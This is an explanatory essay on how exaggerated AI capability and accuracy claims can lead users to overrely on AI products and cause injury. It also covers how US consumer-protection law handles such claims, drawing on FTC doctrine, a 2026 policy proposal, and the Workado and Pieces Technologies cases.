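# Deceptive claims about what AI can do: how they cause harm and how they are regulated

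## How a promotional claim can lead to injury

A capability claim is any statement, name, image or demonstration that a company uses to tell buyers what its artificial intelligence (AI) product can do. Examples include a slogan, a product name suggesting that the machine needs no help, and a video of a car steering itself through traffic. A reliability claim is a capability claim about how often the product is right or safe, usually given as a number such as an accuracy rate or an error rate. People use these claims when deciding whether to buy a product. They may also use them when deciding how closely to watch it afterwards, and someone can be hurt if they don't watch it closely enough.

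A promotional claim can be false, incomplete or unsupported. Suppose the maker of a phone app that examines photographs of moles advertises it as "95% accurate". If the app gets only 80% of moles right, the claim is false. If it reaches 95% only on the sharp, well-lit photographs used in the maker's own test, the number is true, but the maker has left out a limit that matters to a buyer taking photographs in a dim bathroom. If the maker never ran a test, the claim is unsupported, even if the app later proves to be 95% accurate. True statements can also create a gap between how a product is presented and what it can do. Dixon (2020), in *Autonowashing*, coined that word for this gap in vehicle automation.

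In the United States, several parties can act against a seller. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Every state and the District of Columbia lets its attorney general, or chief legal officer, enforce its consumer protection law, according to Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*, a law school course text. Customers and other private plaintiffs can also sue, individually or as a class.

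### Trust, reliance and overreliance

To explain how advertising can lead to injury, we need to distinguish trust from reliance, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 research review by Lee and See, treats trust as an attitude: the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is behaviour, such as a pilot leaving an autopilot engaged or a doctor acting on a diagnostic program's diagnosis. In Lee and See's account, trust guides reliance but does not determine it, because other factors also affect what people do. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may have to use a system they do not much trust.

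Overreliance means acting on an AI system's output, or leaving the system unsupervised, when the system is wrong or unfit for the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same definition and adds that people seldom overrely on purpose. Its example is a programmer who accepts AI-written code with security holes. In an older example from Lee and See, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground.

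Sellers know about the problem. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a survey of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes a Microsoft notice about its Copilot assistant. Microsoft warns there that users may accept incorrect or incomplete outputs. It lists physical harm among the possible results and gives the example of a doctor who accepts an incorrect output.

Overreliance is behaviour, so a questionnaire about trust cannot establish it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not show whether people accept the right advice and reject the wrong advice. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will usually be right without having shown any ability to spot its errors.

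### The argument in five premises

The case for treating inflated AI claims as a safety problem, and for using the law against them, rests on five premises:

1. The claim is false, misleading or unsupported.
2. The claim raises users' trust in the product.
3. Higher trust changes what users do.
4. The change in behaviour injures people.
5. Legal action can reduce the injury.

Dixon had already described much of this chain for cars. In a passage that Gizmodo quoted, Dixon describes a company that exaggerates what its system can do because it wants short-term profit. Customers form their ideas about the system long before they first use it, Dixon argues, and those who think it is more autonomous than it is are more likely to overtrust and misuse it, which raises the risk of an accident. The fifth premise, about the law, is an addition to Dixon's chain.

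Any link can fail while the others hold. The first depends on what the product could do when the seller made the claim, which is hard to establish for software that changes every few months. The second fails if buyers discount advertising, or if their trust comes from somewhere else, such as experience. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom had at first examined the system's work but stopped "once I know it is doing a good job". The third is weaker than it looks, for the reasons Lee and See gave, since workload and deadlines also affect whether anyone checks. The fourth requires more than mistakes, because most mistakes hurt nobody.

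The fifth premise depends on what a court or regulator can order. *Consumer Protection 101*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, lists injunctions, civil penalties, restitution to consumers and the suspension of licences among the remedies available to attorneys general. An injunction can stop a claim before more people act on it. Restitution returns money to people who have already bought the product, so it prevents injury only if the prospect of paying makes sellers more careful. People who have used the product for a year may also keep their habits after the advertisement changes.

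Not every legal action needs all five premises. US deception law covers claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, so a regulator may win without showing that anyone was injured. But if the justification for acting is that the claim injures people, the middle premises must also be true.

Opioids, which are strong and addictive painkillers, are a useful comparison because courts, regulators and economists have examined each of the five premises in the marketing of these drugs. Few other products have such a long record of what sellers claimed, what doctors and patients did, and the deaths and penalties that followed.

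### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how the premises fit together, and where intuition goes wrong. The expected number of injuries from an AI product is:

injuries = uses × error rate × share of errors left unchecked × chance that an unchecked error injures

"Unchecked" errors include those that a user looked for but missed, because they can still injure someone. In a hypothetical example, people use a product 1,000,000 times and it errs in 2% of uses, producing 20,000 errors. Half of these, or 10,000, go unchecked. One in 1,000 unchecked errors injures somebody, so there are 10 injuries. The table keeps this injury rate fixed and changes the other figures.

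| Invented case | Uses | Error rate | Errors left unchecked | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the promotion | 1,000,000 | 2% | 50% | 10 |
| Promotion leads users to check less | 1,000,000 | 2% | 60% | 12 |
| Users check less and the product improves | 1,000,000 | 1% | 60% | 6 |
| The same, with twice as many uses | 2,000,000 | 1% | 60% | 12 |

When the error rate halves, injuries fall to 6 even though overreliance, measured as the share of errors that users let through, has risen. Even if users in this example stopped checking altogether, there would be only 10 injuries, the same number as at the start. A maker who advertised the product as "99% accurate" in the first year would have been wrong, but the same claim would be correct a year later.

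The promotion still caused harm, even though total injuries fell. At the lower error rate, users who still checked half of the errors would have suffered 5 injuries instead of 6. The promotion accounts for the extra injury, but the improvement in the software hides it. A rise or fall in total injuries therefore doesn't show whether a claim caused harm. Measuring its effect requires comparing users who encountered the claim with similar users who did not, at the same error rate.

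The other factors will not stay fixed in real products, either. If people check less after a run of good results, as some people interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues reported, a lower error rate will itself raise the unchecked share. In the same team's experiment, 36 people worked with a coding agent whose output sometimes contained a planted defect that the standard checks did not reveal. They failed to fix 43 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. These figures come from small programming tasks, so they cannot be used in the formula for cars or medicine, but they make an unchecked share above one half seem more plausible.

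Promotion also increases sales, which can raise the number of injuries even if users are no less careful. In the last row of the table, doubling the number of uses brings injuries back to 12 with no change in anyone's care. This makes counts of real incidents hard to interpret. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,339 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and used three language models to pick out those in which people relied on a system without adequate checking. The yearly number rose as AI spread between 2015 and 2025, but without a count of uses, the rise could come from careless users or from more users.

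Whether the added uses increase injuries overall depends on what they replace. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the second million uses replaced a method that would have injured 15 people. The AI product injures 6, so the advertising prevented a net 9 injuries. If the old method would have injured only 2, the same advertising would have caused a net 4.

### What it costs to use AI too little

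Underreliance is the opposite failure, in which people reject or ignore correct output. Lee and See described paper mill operators who refused to use automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) calls underreliance understudied and potentially as harmful as overreliance. It can also be more common. In the question-answering contests that *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) analysed, teams missed 3.9% of their chances to be helped by the AI, while the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. These percentages are based on different sets of cases, and wrong answers in the contests could not injure anyone.

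*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that in medicine, accepting a wrong answer from a chatbot is far worse than rejecting a correct one. A community health worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on training, supervisors and colleagues, and the patient gets the care that was available before. A worker who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. This is a good reason for caution where existing care is sound, but a weaker one where existing care is full of mistakes, because falling back on it then causes harm that nobody attributes to the decision to ignore the chatbot.

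A study at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi provides some evidence on this. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, evaluated AI Consult, a program that reviews clinicians' notes during a visit and shows a red alert when it detects a serious problem. They compared visits to clinicians with and without the tool, 39,849 in all. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or roughly one treatment error avoided for every 14 visits. OpenAI, whose model ran the tool, paid for the study and helped analyze the results.

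Penda's promotion of the tool to its own staff is relevant to AI marketing because it increased reliance on an AI system and was followed by fewer errors. In the first month, Penda gave clinicians little beyond training, and many of them ignored alerts that its reviewers judged to be good. Managers and respected colleagues then began to promote the tool by explaining its strengths and limitations, coaching individuals and showing them how often they left red alerts unresolved. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, too small to distinguish from chance, and 12.7% in the period that followed. Penda also made the software faster between the two periods, so the improvement cannot be attributed to promotion alone.

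In 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported a randomised trial of the same tool, with 9,691 patients, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Expert reviewers more often judged diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate when clinicians had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those clinicians' patients, compared with 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool, but plausible values ranged from a sizeable benefit to a slight harm. Better decisions had therefore not measurably reduced treatment failure. The fourth premise also depends on a link between decisions and outcomes, in its case from worse decisions to injury.

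Underuse may be part of the explanation. The trial's experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated about 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of those cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. Patients might have benefited if a seller had accurately told these clinicians how often the alerts were sound. Legal action that deterred the seller from making that accurate claim, as well as false ones, could deprive patients of this benefit.

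## When a claim about AI is legally deceptive

The US legal test for misleading claims predates chatbots. In October 1983 the FTC (1983) condensed past decisions into a letter to Congress, the *Policy Statement on Deception*, or Deception Statement. Two commissioners dissented, but a federal appeals court cited it with approval in *Kraft v. FTC* (1992), according to a legal outline from the New York Intellectual Property Law Association (NYIPLA). The test has three elements: there must be a representation, omission or practice; it must be likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances; and it must be material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do.

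### What the seller conveys

An express claim states something outright. If the maker of a mole-checking app advertises it as "95% accurate", the claim is clear, and the only question is whether it is true. An implied claim is one that consumers infer. The FTC can often identify it from the advertisement alone, for example from how phrases are placed together. The label on Listerine mouthwash put "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a mention of colds and sore throats, and the FTC found that buyers would infer from the combination that Listerine could prevent or cure those illnesses. When the meaning is less clear, the agency needs outside evidence, such as a consumer survey.

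Leaving out a fact is deceptive when consumers need it to avoid being misled by a claim or by a reasonable expectation. The maker of the mole app may be deceiving consumers if it leaves out the conditions of its test. Sellers do not have to disclose everything that buyers would find useful, but offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for the purpose it is sold for. A company that sells clinics a chatbot for deciding which patients to see first therefore implies that the chatbot can do that job, even if its brochure never mentions accuracy.

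The FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression, the overall message it leaves. It found that many advertisements for Anacin, a painkiller, conveyed that research had proved the product superior, although they generally did not use the word "established". One court described the method as looking at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". A web page for a medical chatbot might combine a true benchmark score, a photograph of a doctor and a patient's thanks, and so lead readers to believe that doctors have tested the chatbot on patients, even though no sentence on the page says so.

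### Reasonable consumers, and what matters to them

A seller is not liable for unreasonable misunderstandings, such as the belief, in the FTC's example, that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a reading can be reasonable without being the most common one, and it is enough to mislead a significant minority of reasonable consumers. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

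When a seller aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. Terminally ill people may be especially susceptible to an exaggerated promise of a cure, while doctors reading a drug advertisement have knowledge that other readers lack. So the same claim about a program that reads medical images could be acceptable in a pitch to radiologists but deceptive in an app for frightened patients.

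The agency also hesitates to sue over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because a seller who lies about them loses repeat customers. People often ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they cannot easily judge the answers, even if the chatbot is cheap and they use it every day.

The FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express or if it concerns health, safety, purpose, effectiveness or cost. A claim can also be material because it affects what people do after they buy. In 1982 the FTC brought a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting oil filters, which could mislead someone who already owned the car. Similarly, a claim that persuades an owner to rely too much on a machine and stop watching it could be material even if the owner would have bought the machine anyway.

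Intent is not one of the three elements of deception, so a founder who sincerely believes that a product never invents facts can still deceive people by saying so in an ad. But evidence that the seller intended to convey a particular meaning helps the FTC's case, because the agency presumes that meaning is a reasonable interpretation of the claim and infers that it mattered to buyers.

The FTC also does not have to prove actual injury, as the NYIPLA outline notes. In the Deception Statement, "injury" means that consumers would probably have chosen differently had they known the truth, which is the same as materiality. A buyer who pays for the wrong app because of a deceptive claim is injured in this sense, even without physical harm.

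### Unfairness

A practice can break the same federal law without deceiving anyone, if it is unfair. Under the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness, the injury must be substantial, must not be outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition, and must be one that consumers could not reasonably have avoided. The agency had used its unfairness power more freely in the 1970s, against what it saw as violations of "public policy", which caused alarm in Congress. The requirement to weigh injury against benefits became part of the statute in 1994, according to an FTC account.

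The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* that a deception charge, unlike an unfairness charge, doesn't require weighing harm against benefits. Suppose a company sells clinics an alert system that reduces treatment errors, as the one in Nairobi appears to have done, but advertises twice the real reduction. The benefit to patients would count in the company's favour if the charge were unfairness, but it would be no defence to a deception charge.

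Failing to disclose information can also be an unfair practice. The FTC requires sellers of home insulation to disclose a standard measure of its performance. It based that general duty on unfairness because, without a standard measure, buyers could not reasonably avoid choosing badly. A regulator could make a similar argument about AI products whose makers publish no comparable error rates, though it would first have to show substantial injury.

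### Where puffery ends

Puffery is exaggerated praise that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, and the FTC generally does not act against it. One company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and defended the phrase as puffery. The FTC rejected that defense because the phrase, among the seller's other gross exaggerations, added credence to the suggestion that the antenna was better than its rivals. In an earlier case, against Pfizer, the agency had described puffery as praise for which nobody would expect documentation. That is a good working test, and under it some phrases common in AI marketing are puffery and others are not.

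A Florida complaint quotes the line "a team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Nobody would take the "team" literally, and the line specifies no subject, task or error rate. People with doctorates also make mistakes, so it is hard to say what result would prove the line false. But a doctorate is a real qualification, and companies publish their models' scores on graduate-level science questions. A buyer could reasonably take the line as a promise that the answers deserve the same deference as a specialist's. Alone on a billboard, the line is probably puffery. Beside a chart of exam scores, or on a page that encourages users to ask about drug doses, it looks much more like the "electronic miracle" claim than puffery.

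A claim that a tool is "hallucination-free" is easier to judge, because a single confirmed hallucination disproves it. A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. A seller might reply that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, so buyers take the phrase to mean only "unusually dependable". A better defence is that the phrase has a narrow technical meaning, such as that every citation leads to a real document. But a lawyer could reasonably take it to mean that the tool also describes the cited cases correctly, so this defence works only if the advertisement makes the narrow meaning plain.

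Someone who reads "AI doctor" might believe that the product has a medical licence, or that it is as good as a doctor. The seller can reasonably argue against the first reading because the word "AI" makes clear that the product is software. The second is harder to defend against because the seller is using the comparison to suggest competence. The FTC acted against DoNotPay, which had promoted its "robot lawyer" as comparable to a human professional, as Keith Fentonmiller recalls in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026). Some states now have specific rules for such titles instead of relying on the general test for deception. Athni (2026), in *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals*, reports that California bars AI systems from using letters such as MD or RN after a name. In Tennessee, presenting an AI system as a licensed mental health professional is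 a deceptive trade practice.

The case for treating "safe for teens" as a factual claim about a chatbot seems clearly stronger than the case against. A parent could reasonably infer that the company had tested how the chatbot responds to a teenager in distress, and whether it ran those tests is a matter of fact. The FTC has also demanded "scrupulous accuracy" in claims about safety, and it presumes that such claims are material. The best defence of the phrase is that safety is relative. Parents do not think that a child can never fall off a bicycle sold as safe for children, and they may understand "safe for teens" as a promise of content filters and parental controls.

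The FTC can examine images as well as text, so a staged demonstration can be deceptive even if it contains no words. If a video shows a robot folding laundry while a hidden operator controls it, viewers will believe that the robot did the work by itself. A company can defend a cut that removes 30 seconds of loading time by saying that everyone expects promotional films to be edited, and it can say that a film showed a plan for the future if the film was clearly labeled as a concept. Neither defense works when the edit conceals human help or the nine failed attempts before the successful one, because a buyer would want to know about both.

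It is harder to judge whether a product name is deceptive. The FTC has used "Danish pastry" as an example of a name that doesn't deceive, but people already commonly understood that the pastry need not be Danish. A company can argue that customers similarly learn what its product's name means by using the product. However, a new name such as "Full Self-Driving", for a system that a driver must supervise, has no such established meaning, and it appears to describe what the car does. People also come across product names in headlines and conversation, without any explanation.

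### When a disclaimer is enough

A disclaimer can cure a misleading impression if consumers are likely to see it, understand it and correct their belief. The FTC once accepted a contest advertisement with a possibly misleading headline because people had to read the text to enter, and the text corrected any false impression. A court of appeals rejected the FTC's view that no added wording could keep the slogan "Instant Tax Refund" from being misleading. Fine print can be enough for a minor qualification. In a case about surveys of repair technicians, the FTC let the company, Litton, disclose in fine print that the technicians serviced Litton's brand and one other.

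Fine print does not excuse a deceptive advertisement when it has to contradict the main message. Many people read only the headline, and in a case about a supermarket's advertisements, the FTC agreed that very few readers would read the small type. Listerine's makers stated that the product did not absolutely prevent colds, then promised fewer colds, and the FTC held that the first statement did not correct the second. A seller that attracts a customer with a deceptive claim may break the law even if the customer learns the truth before paying. A warning that appears only when a new owner sets up the software may therefore come too late to excuse the advertisement.

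Some companies market medical chatbots as doctors despite disclaimers to the contrary. Athni gives the example of Doctronic, which markets its chatbot as an AI doctor but states in its disclaimers that the chatbot is unlicensed, does not practise medicine and does not provide medical advice. In January 2026 Utah partnered with the company to automate routine prescription renewals. The state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the programme, warning that renewals require continuing clinical judgement, including checks for side effects.

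Under the Deception Statement, the two kinds of denial should be treated differently. A prominent notice that the product has no medical licence is compatible with the words "AI doctor" and could correct a false belief about licensing. A notice that the product gives no medical advice contradicts those words, because medical advice is what a patient would consult a doctor for. If the patient describes a rash and the chatbot names a cream, the patient has good reason to ignore the notice. The company would have a better case if it stated specific limits next to the title, such as which conditions the product cannot assess.

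### The 2026 proposal on "suppressed accuracy"

In July 2026 the FTC proposed to apply deception law to the way companies shape their AI systems' answers. Its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) carries out an executive order in which President Trump told the agency to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The draft came almost four months after the order's deadline, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*.

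The FTC reasons that AI companies have told customers, expressly and by implication, that their systems aim to give the best output that technology and resources allow. Consumers therefore reasonably expect those systems "to produce truthful and accurate outputs", as quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services*. A company that steers its system towards some other goal without telling users is likely to deceive them. Spencer Fane reports that, as evidence of trust, the FTC cites data suggesting that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. That figure cannot show that companies' promises caused people to do so.

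Under the FTC's proposed policy statement, an error alone is not deception. The FTC's view is that hallucinations resulting from technical limits do not break the law, but misrepresenting how often they occur may, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). If a chatbot gets one answer in 20 wrong, its maker would not be in breach for the wrong answers alone, but could be for advertising an error rate of one in 1,000.

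In a joint comment opposing the proposal, the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and 20 other attorneys general wrote that, as the technology improves, hallucinations may become something developers could reduce but have chosen not to. For instance, a developer might let a model guess because users prefer a confident answer to "I don't know". It would then be hard to tell a technical limitation from a design decision.

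The FTC's warning about state laws drew more opposition. The agency argued that a company that steers its system to comply with a state law may still be deceiving consumers unless it makes the different objective clear to them. A sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough. The main example is Colorado, which in May 2026 replaced its law on AI discrimination with a narrower one. When it announced the proposal, the FTC (2026) said that such a law is "impliedly preempted", meaning that federal law overrides it to the extent that the two conflict, even without an express provision.

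The attorneys general replied that only Congress or the courts can decide that federal law overrides state law. They also argued that developers shape AI output at every stage, starting with the choice of training data, so the output is not neutral before a state interferes with it. They added that consumers expect products to comply with the law. Arnold & Porter notes that anti-discrimination safeguards can arguably coexist with truthful disclosure, in which case state and federal law would not directly conflict. The FTC might answer that state laws still obstruct federal law if they push developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully.

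There is much less disagreement about capability claims. The Massachusetts Attorney General and the others agreed that consumers rely on AI companies' public statements and that the law can hold companies to them. ACT, a technology trade group, also supported enforcement against companies that misrepresent what a product can do or how accurate it is, but asked the FTC to require evidence in each case.

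The proposal was still pending on August 19, when the lawyer Anthony DiResta summarised it in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (2026), and no final version seems to have followed by early December 2026. Adoption would change less than the dispute suggests, because a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, as the law firm BCLP notes in *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, and the FTC can already act against a false error rate under the 1983 test.

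### Why free speech does not protect a false advertisement

The First Amendment protects advertising mainly because it gives buyers information. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the government may ban advertisements that mislead buyers, since they do not serve that purpose. The rule applies to commercial speech, which in the simplest case means speech that proposes a sale. An accuracy rate on a sales page is commercial speech. The FTC (2016) expressly limited a later restatement of its deception test to commercial speech.

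The law on deceptive claims may not cover a chatbot's answer to a question about history. In the Techdirt article, Fentonmiller argues that what the FTC calls steering is what the Supreme Court calls editing, which the Constitution protects. He points out that in 2004 the FTC declined to challenge Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, then the agency's chairman, said a challenge would have meant evaluating the news itself, a task the First Amendment leaves to the public. The Cato Institute makes a similar argument about state law, saying that Colorado's new law would violate developers' free speech rights by forcing them to alter or withhold output.

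Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, not editorial judgement. That reply is convincing when a company has promised something specific, for example that its chatbot never favours a political party, and has secretly trained it to favour one. It is much less convincing when the company has promised only that the chatbot is "helpful". The FTC would first have to interpret "helpful", which looks like puffery, as a guarantee of accuracy, and then decide which answers about history were accurate.

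## What evidence a seller needs for a reliability claim

An advertised error rate is easier to judge than the word "helpful" because a test could show whether the rate is right. US law requires sellers to have evidence, which lawyers call substantiation, for objective claims like this before making them.

The rule comes from a 1972 case, recounted by the law firm Davis+Gilbert, in which the FTC considered Pfizer's claim that one of its products would anaesthetise nerves in sunburned skin. The FTC decided that a company needs a "reasonable basis" for this kind of claim before making it. A seller without that basis breaks the law even if the product works as advertised, according to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* (1973), a note in the Duke Law Journal.

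A seller can be punished for making an objective claim without good grounds, even if the claim is true, because the seller has misled buyers about the evidence. In a 1984 policy statement, the FTC reasoned that an objective claim implies that the seller has good grounds for it, and that buyers would rely on it less if they knew the seller had none.

Later evidence may lead the FTC to drop a case, if it proves the claim true, or to write a narrower order, but a company can't use it to replace evidence that was missing when it made the claim. If an AI company has changed its model since the advertisement ran, a new test measures a different product from the one advertised.

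### How much evidence is enough

The FTC's 1984 statement lists six factors, carried over from Pfizer, that determine what counts as a reasonable basis: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable. These factors can conflict. An error by a program that summarises hospital records can contribute to a patient's injury, which is a reason to require strong evidence. But hospitals benefit from hearing about a good program, and they won't hear about it from the seller if the required tests cost more than the seller could ever earn.

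For claims about health and safety, and for many about effectiveness, the FTC asks for "competent and reliable scientific evidence", according to Arnold & Porter (2011). The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) against Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text, defines the phrase. It means tests, analyses, research or studies that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, and that the profession generally accepts as yielding accurate results. The order also has a looser standard, "competent and reliable evidence", which accepts other evidence based on professional expertise as well.

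Mentioning proof also raises the standard of evidence a seller must meet. If an advertisement says "tests prove", the seller must have tests that prove the claim. *POM Wonderful, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), a D.C. Circuit decision about pomegranate juice, distinguishes efficacy claims, which say only that a product works, from establishment claims, which suggest that science has shown it works. An efficacy claim needs a reasonable basis under the six factors. A seller who says "medically proven", or uses pictures that suggest scientific backing, needs enough evidence to satisfy the relevant scientists.

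An exact accuracy rate is an efficacy claim, and it probably also implies that the product was tested. Nobody can know that a product is right 98.3% of the time without counting its errors, so a reasonable buyer would infer that someone tested it on the kind of work it is sold for.

### The dispute over pomegranate juice

POM Wonderful, its owners and an affiliated company spent more than $35 million on research into pomegranates. From 2003 to 2010 POM advertised studies that supposedly showed its products could treat, prevent or reduce the risk of heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. One result it advertised, a 30% decrease in arterial plaque, came from a study in which ten patients drank the juice and nine did not. Two larger trials, with 73 and 289 patients, compared the juice with a placebo and found no significant difference in the same measure. Both trials were complete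 by 2006, but POM kept advertising the 30% figure, including in a $1 million campaign in 2008 and 2009.

The D.C. Circuit readily upheld the finding that POM had deceived people, but had more difficulty with what evidence POM would need before making such claims again. The FTC had demanded at least two randomised controlled trials, which randomly assign people to a treatment or comparison group, for any claim that a product treats or prevents a disease. It argued that a single trial can give a misleading result by chance or because its patients were unusual, that it had required two trials before, and that POM had a history of misrepresenting research.

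The court accepted a requirement of one trial but struck down the fixed minimum of two. The older two-trial cases involved comparisons between painkillers, where results depend on how patients perceive pain. The FTC's own experts wanted two trials for heart disease but thought that one could be enough for the other two conditions. Another part of the order already required POM to consider the whole body of relevant evidence, so it could no longer pick out one favourable result. The judges also considered a hypothetical supplement that a single large, excellent trial had shown to prevent a disease. The FTC's order would have barred the seller from advertising that result without a misleading disclaimer, which would defeat the First Amendment's purpose in protecting advertising.

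The court had the better argument, and POM's own history supports it. The plaque study that POM relied on had no placebo group, and the first placebo-controlled trial of the same measure found no benefit, so one good trial was enough to expose the problem. The court still left the FTC free to require two trials where it can justify them.

For AI, the type of claim matters more than the number of trials. The judges accepted the demand for a randomised trial because POM had claimed that its juice caused a change in people's health. A company that says its alert system reduces treatment failures is making the same kind of claim and needs the same kind of evidence, which the trial in Kenya did not provide. But to support a statement about how often experts consider its alerts sound, a company could have experts review a fair sample of them. Requiring a randomised trial for that statement would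 keep a useful fact from clinicians without making it more accurate.

### A procedure for testing an AI product

The records that Workado must keep give a good idea of what the FTC looks for in an AI test. They include the reasons for choosing the methods and measures, the test data and its sources, the steps taken to keep training data out of the test, the reasons why the data suit the expected use, and any confusion matrices, which are tables that count each kind of right and wrong answer. The order binds only Workado, but together with the general rules it suggests a procedure that any seller could follow:

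1. Define the error, and count each kind separately. If 20 of 1,000 moles are cancerous, an app that calls every mole harmless is 98% accurate and misses every cancer.
2. Choose cases that match the advertised use, and make sure that the model did not train on them. For a mole app sold to the public, that means photographs that ordinary people took with their own phones, on every skin colour and part of the body that the advertising covers.
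3. Fix the version. Record the model, its settings and the instructions that the company adds behind the scenes, because changing any of them can change the answers.
4. Report the uncertainty. If the app is right about 95 of 100 moles, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. If it is right about 950 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 93% to 96%.
5. Test again after an update, or stop using the old number. Workado needs adequate and timely evidence every time it repeats a claim, as well as the first time.

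A benchmark score often fails the second step. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that developers use to compare models, and a score on it supports claims about similar tasks. A medical exam question states the relevant facts and usually offers a choice of answers, whereas a patient may describe a rash badly, forget to mention a new medicine and stop reading after the first sentence of the reply. The developer may also have run the benchmark with more computing power than customers get, or the questions may have leaked into the training data. A benchmark can be good evidence when it closely resembles the job, as a large set of real scanned invoices would for a program that reads them.

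### Workado's 98% claim

Workado advertised that its AI Content Detector could tell human writing from AI writing with 98.3% accuracy, and from September 2023 it charged $49 a month for unlimited use. It said the detector had been "trained on blog posts, Wikipedia, essays, and more". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built nor trained the underlying model. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

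The 98.3% figure came from the students' test on academic text. Workado's customers mostly checked marketing copy and other everyday writing, and the company never tested the detector on that. The students had tested the model on a mix of human and AI text that was not academic, and had published the results. Its best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The second of those numbers became the famous one, and an FTC press release loosely described it as an "accuracy rate" of just 53% on general-purpose content. It is the share of AI texts that the detector caught, whereas accuracy also counts the human texts that it correctly identified as human. If both results came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, which the complaint doesn't specify, the detector must have been right about roughly 96% of the human texts. Out of 1,000 texts of each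 kind, it would have missed 468 AI texts and wrongly flagged 42 human ones.

Misses hurt a marketer who wants to know whether copy will pass as human, while false alarms hurt a student whom a teacher accuses of cheating. The false alarm rate can't be determined from either the 98% or the 53% figure. The FTC's case doesn't depend on the distinction, since 74.5% is also far below 98.3% and Workado had no relevant test of its own. But a regulator that wants sellers to define their errors should also define the errors it reports in press releases.

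Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The order lasts 20 years and bars claims about how well its detectors work unless the company has adequate evidence. Workado also had to tell customers by email that the FTC said it lacked proof. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a further duty to post a description of the evidence on the company's website within a day of making a claim. That duty appears neither in the text of the order nor in the FTC's summary of the final version. The omission is unfortunate because the description would have let customers compare the test with their own use before they paid.

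The FTC approved the final order in August 2025. A month earlier, the White House's AI Action Plan had told the agency to try to change or set aside orders that unduly burden AI innovation. DiResta takes the case as a sign that the agency still expects companies to have evidence for their accuracy claims, even as it retreats from restricting AI tools.

### Pieces Technologies and the rarest errors

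Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that summarizes patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised that the software would write clinical notes for a hospital's doctors and nurses "so they don't have to" (quoted in *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, by the law firm Kelley Drye). It also claimed a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data, according to a 2024 press release from the Texas Attorney General.

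Some simple mathematics shows how much testing that claim needs. Suppose that reviewers check *n* summaries and find no severe errors. If the true error rate is *p* and errors occur independently of one another, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest rate that the reviewers cannot rule out is the one that would produce a clean result just 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

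The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

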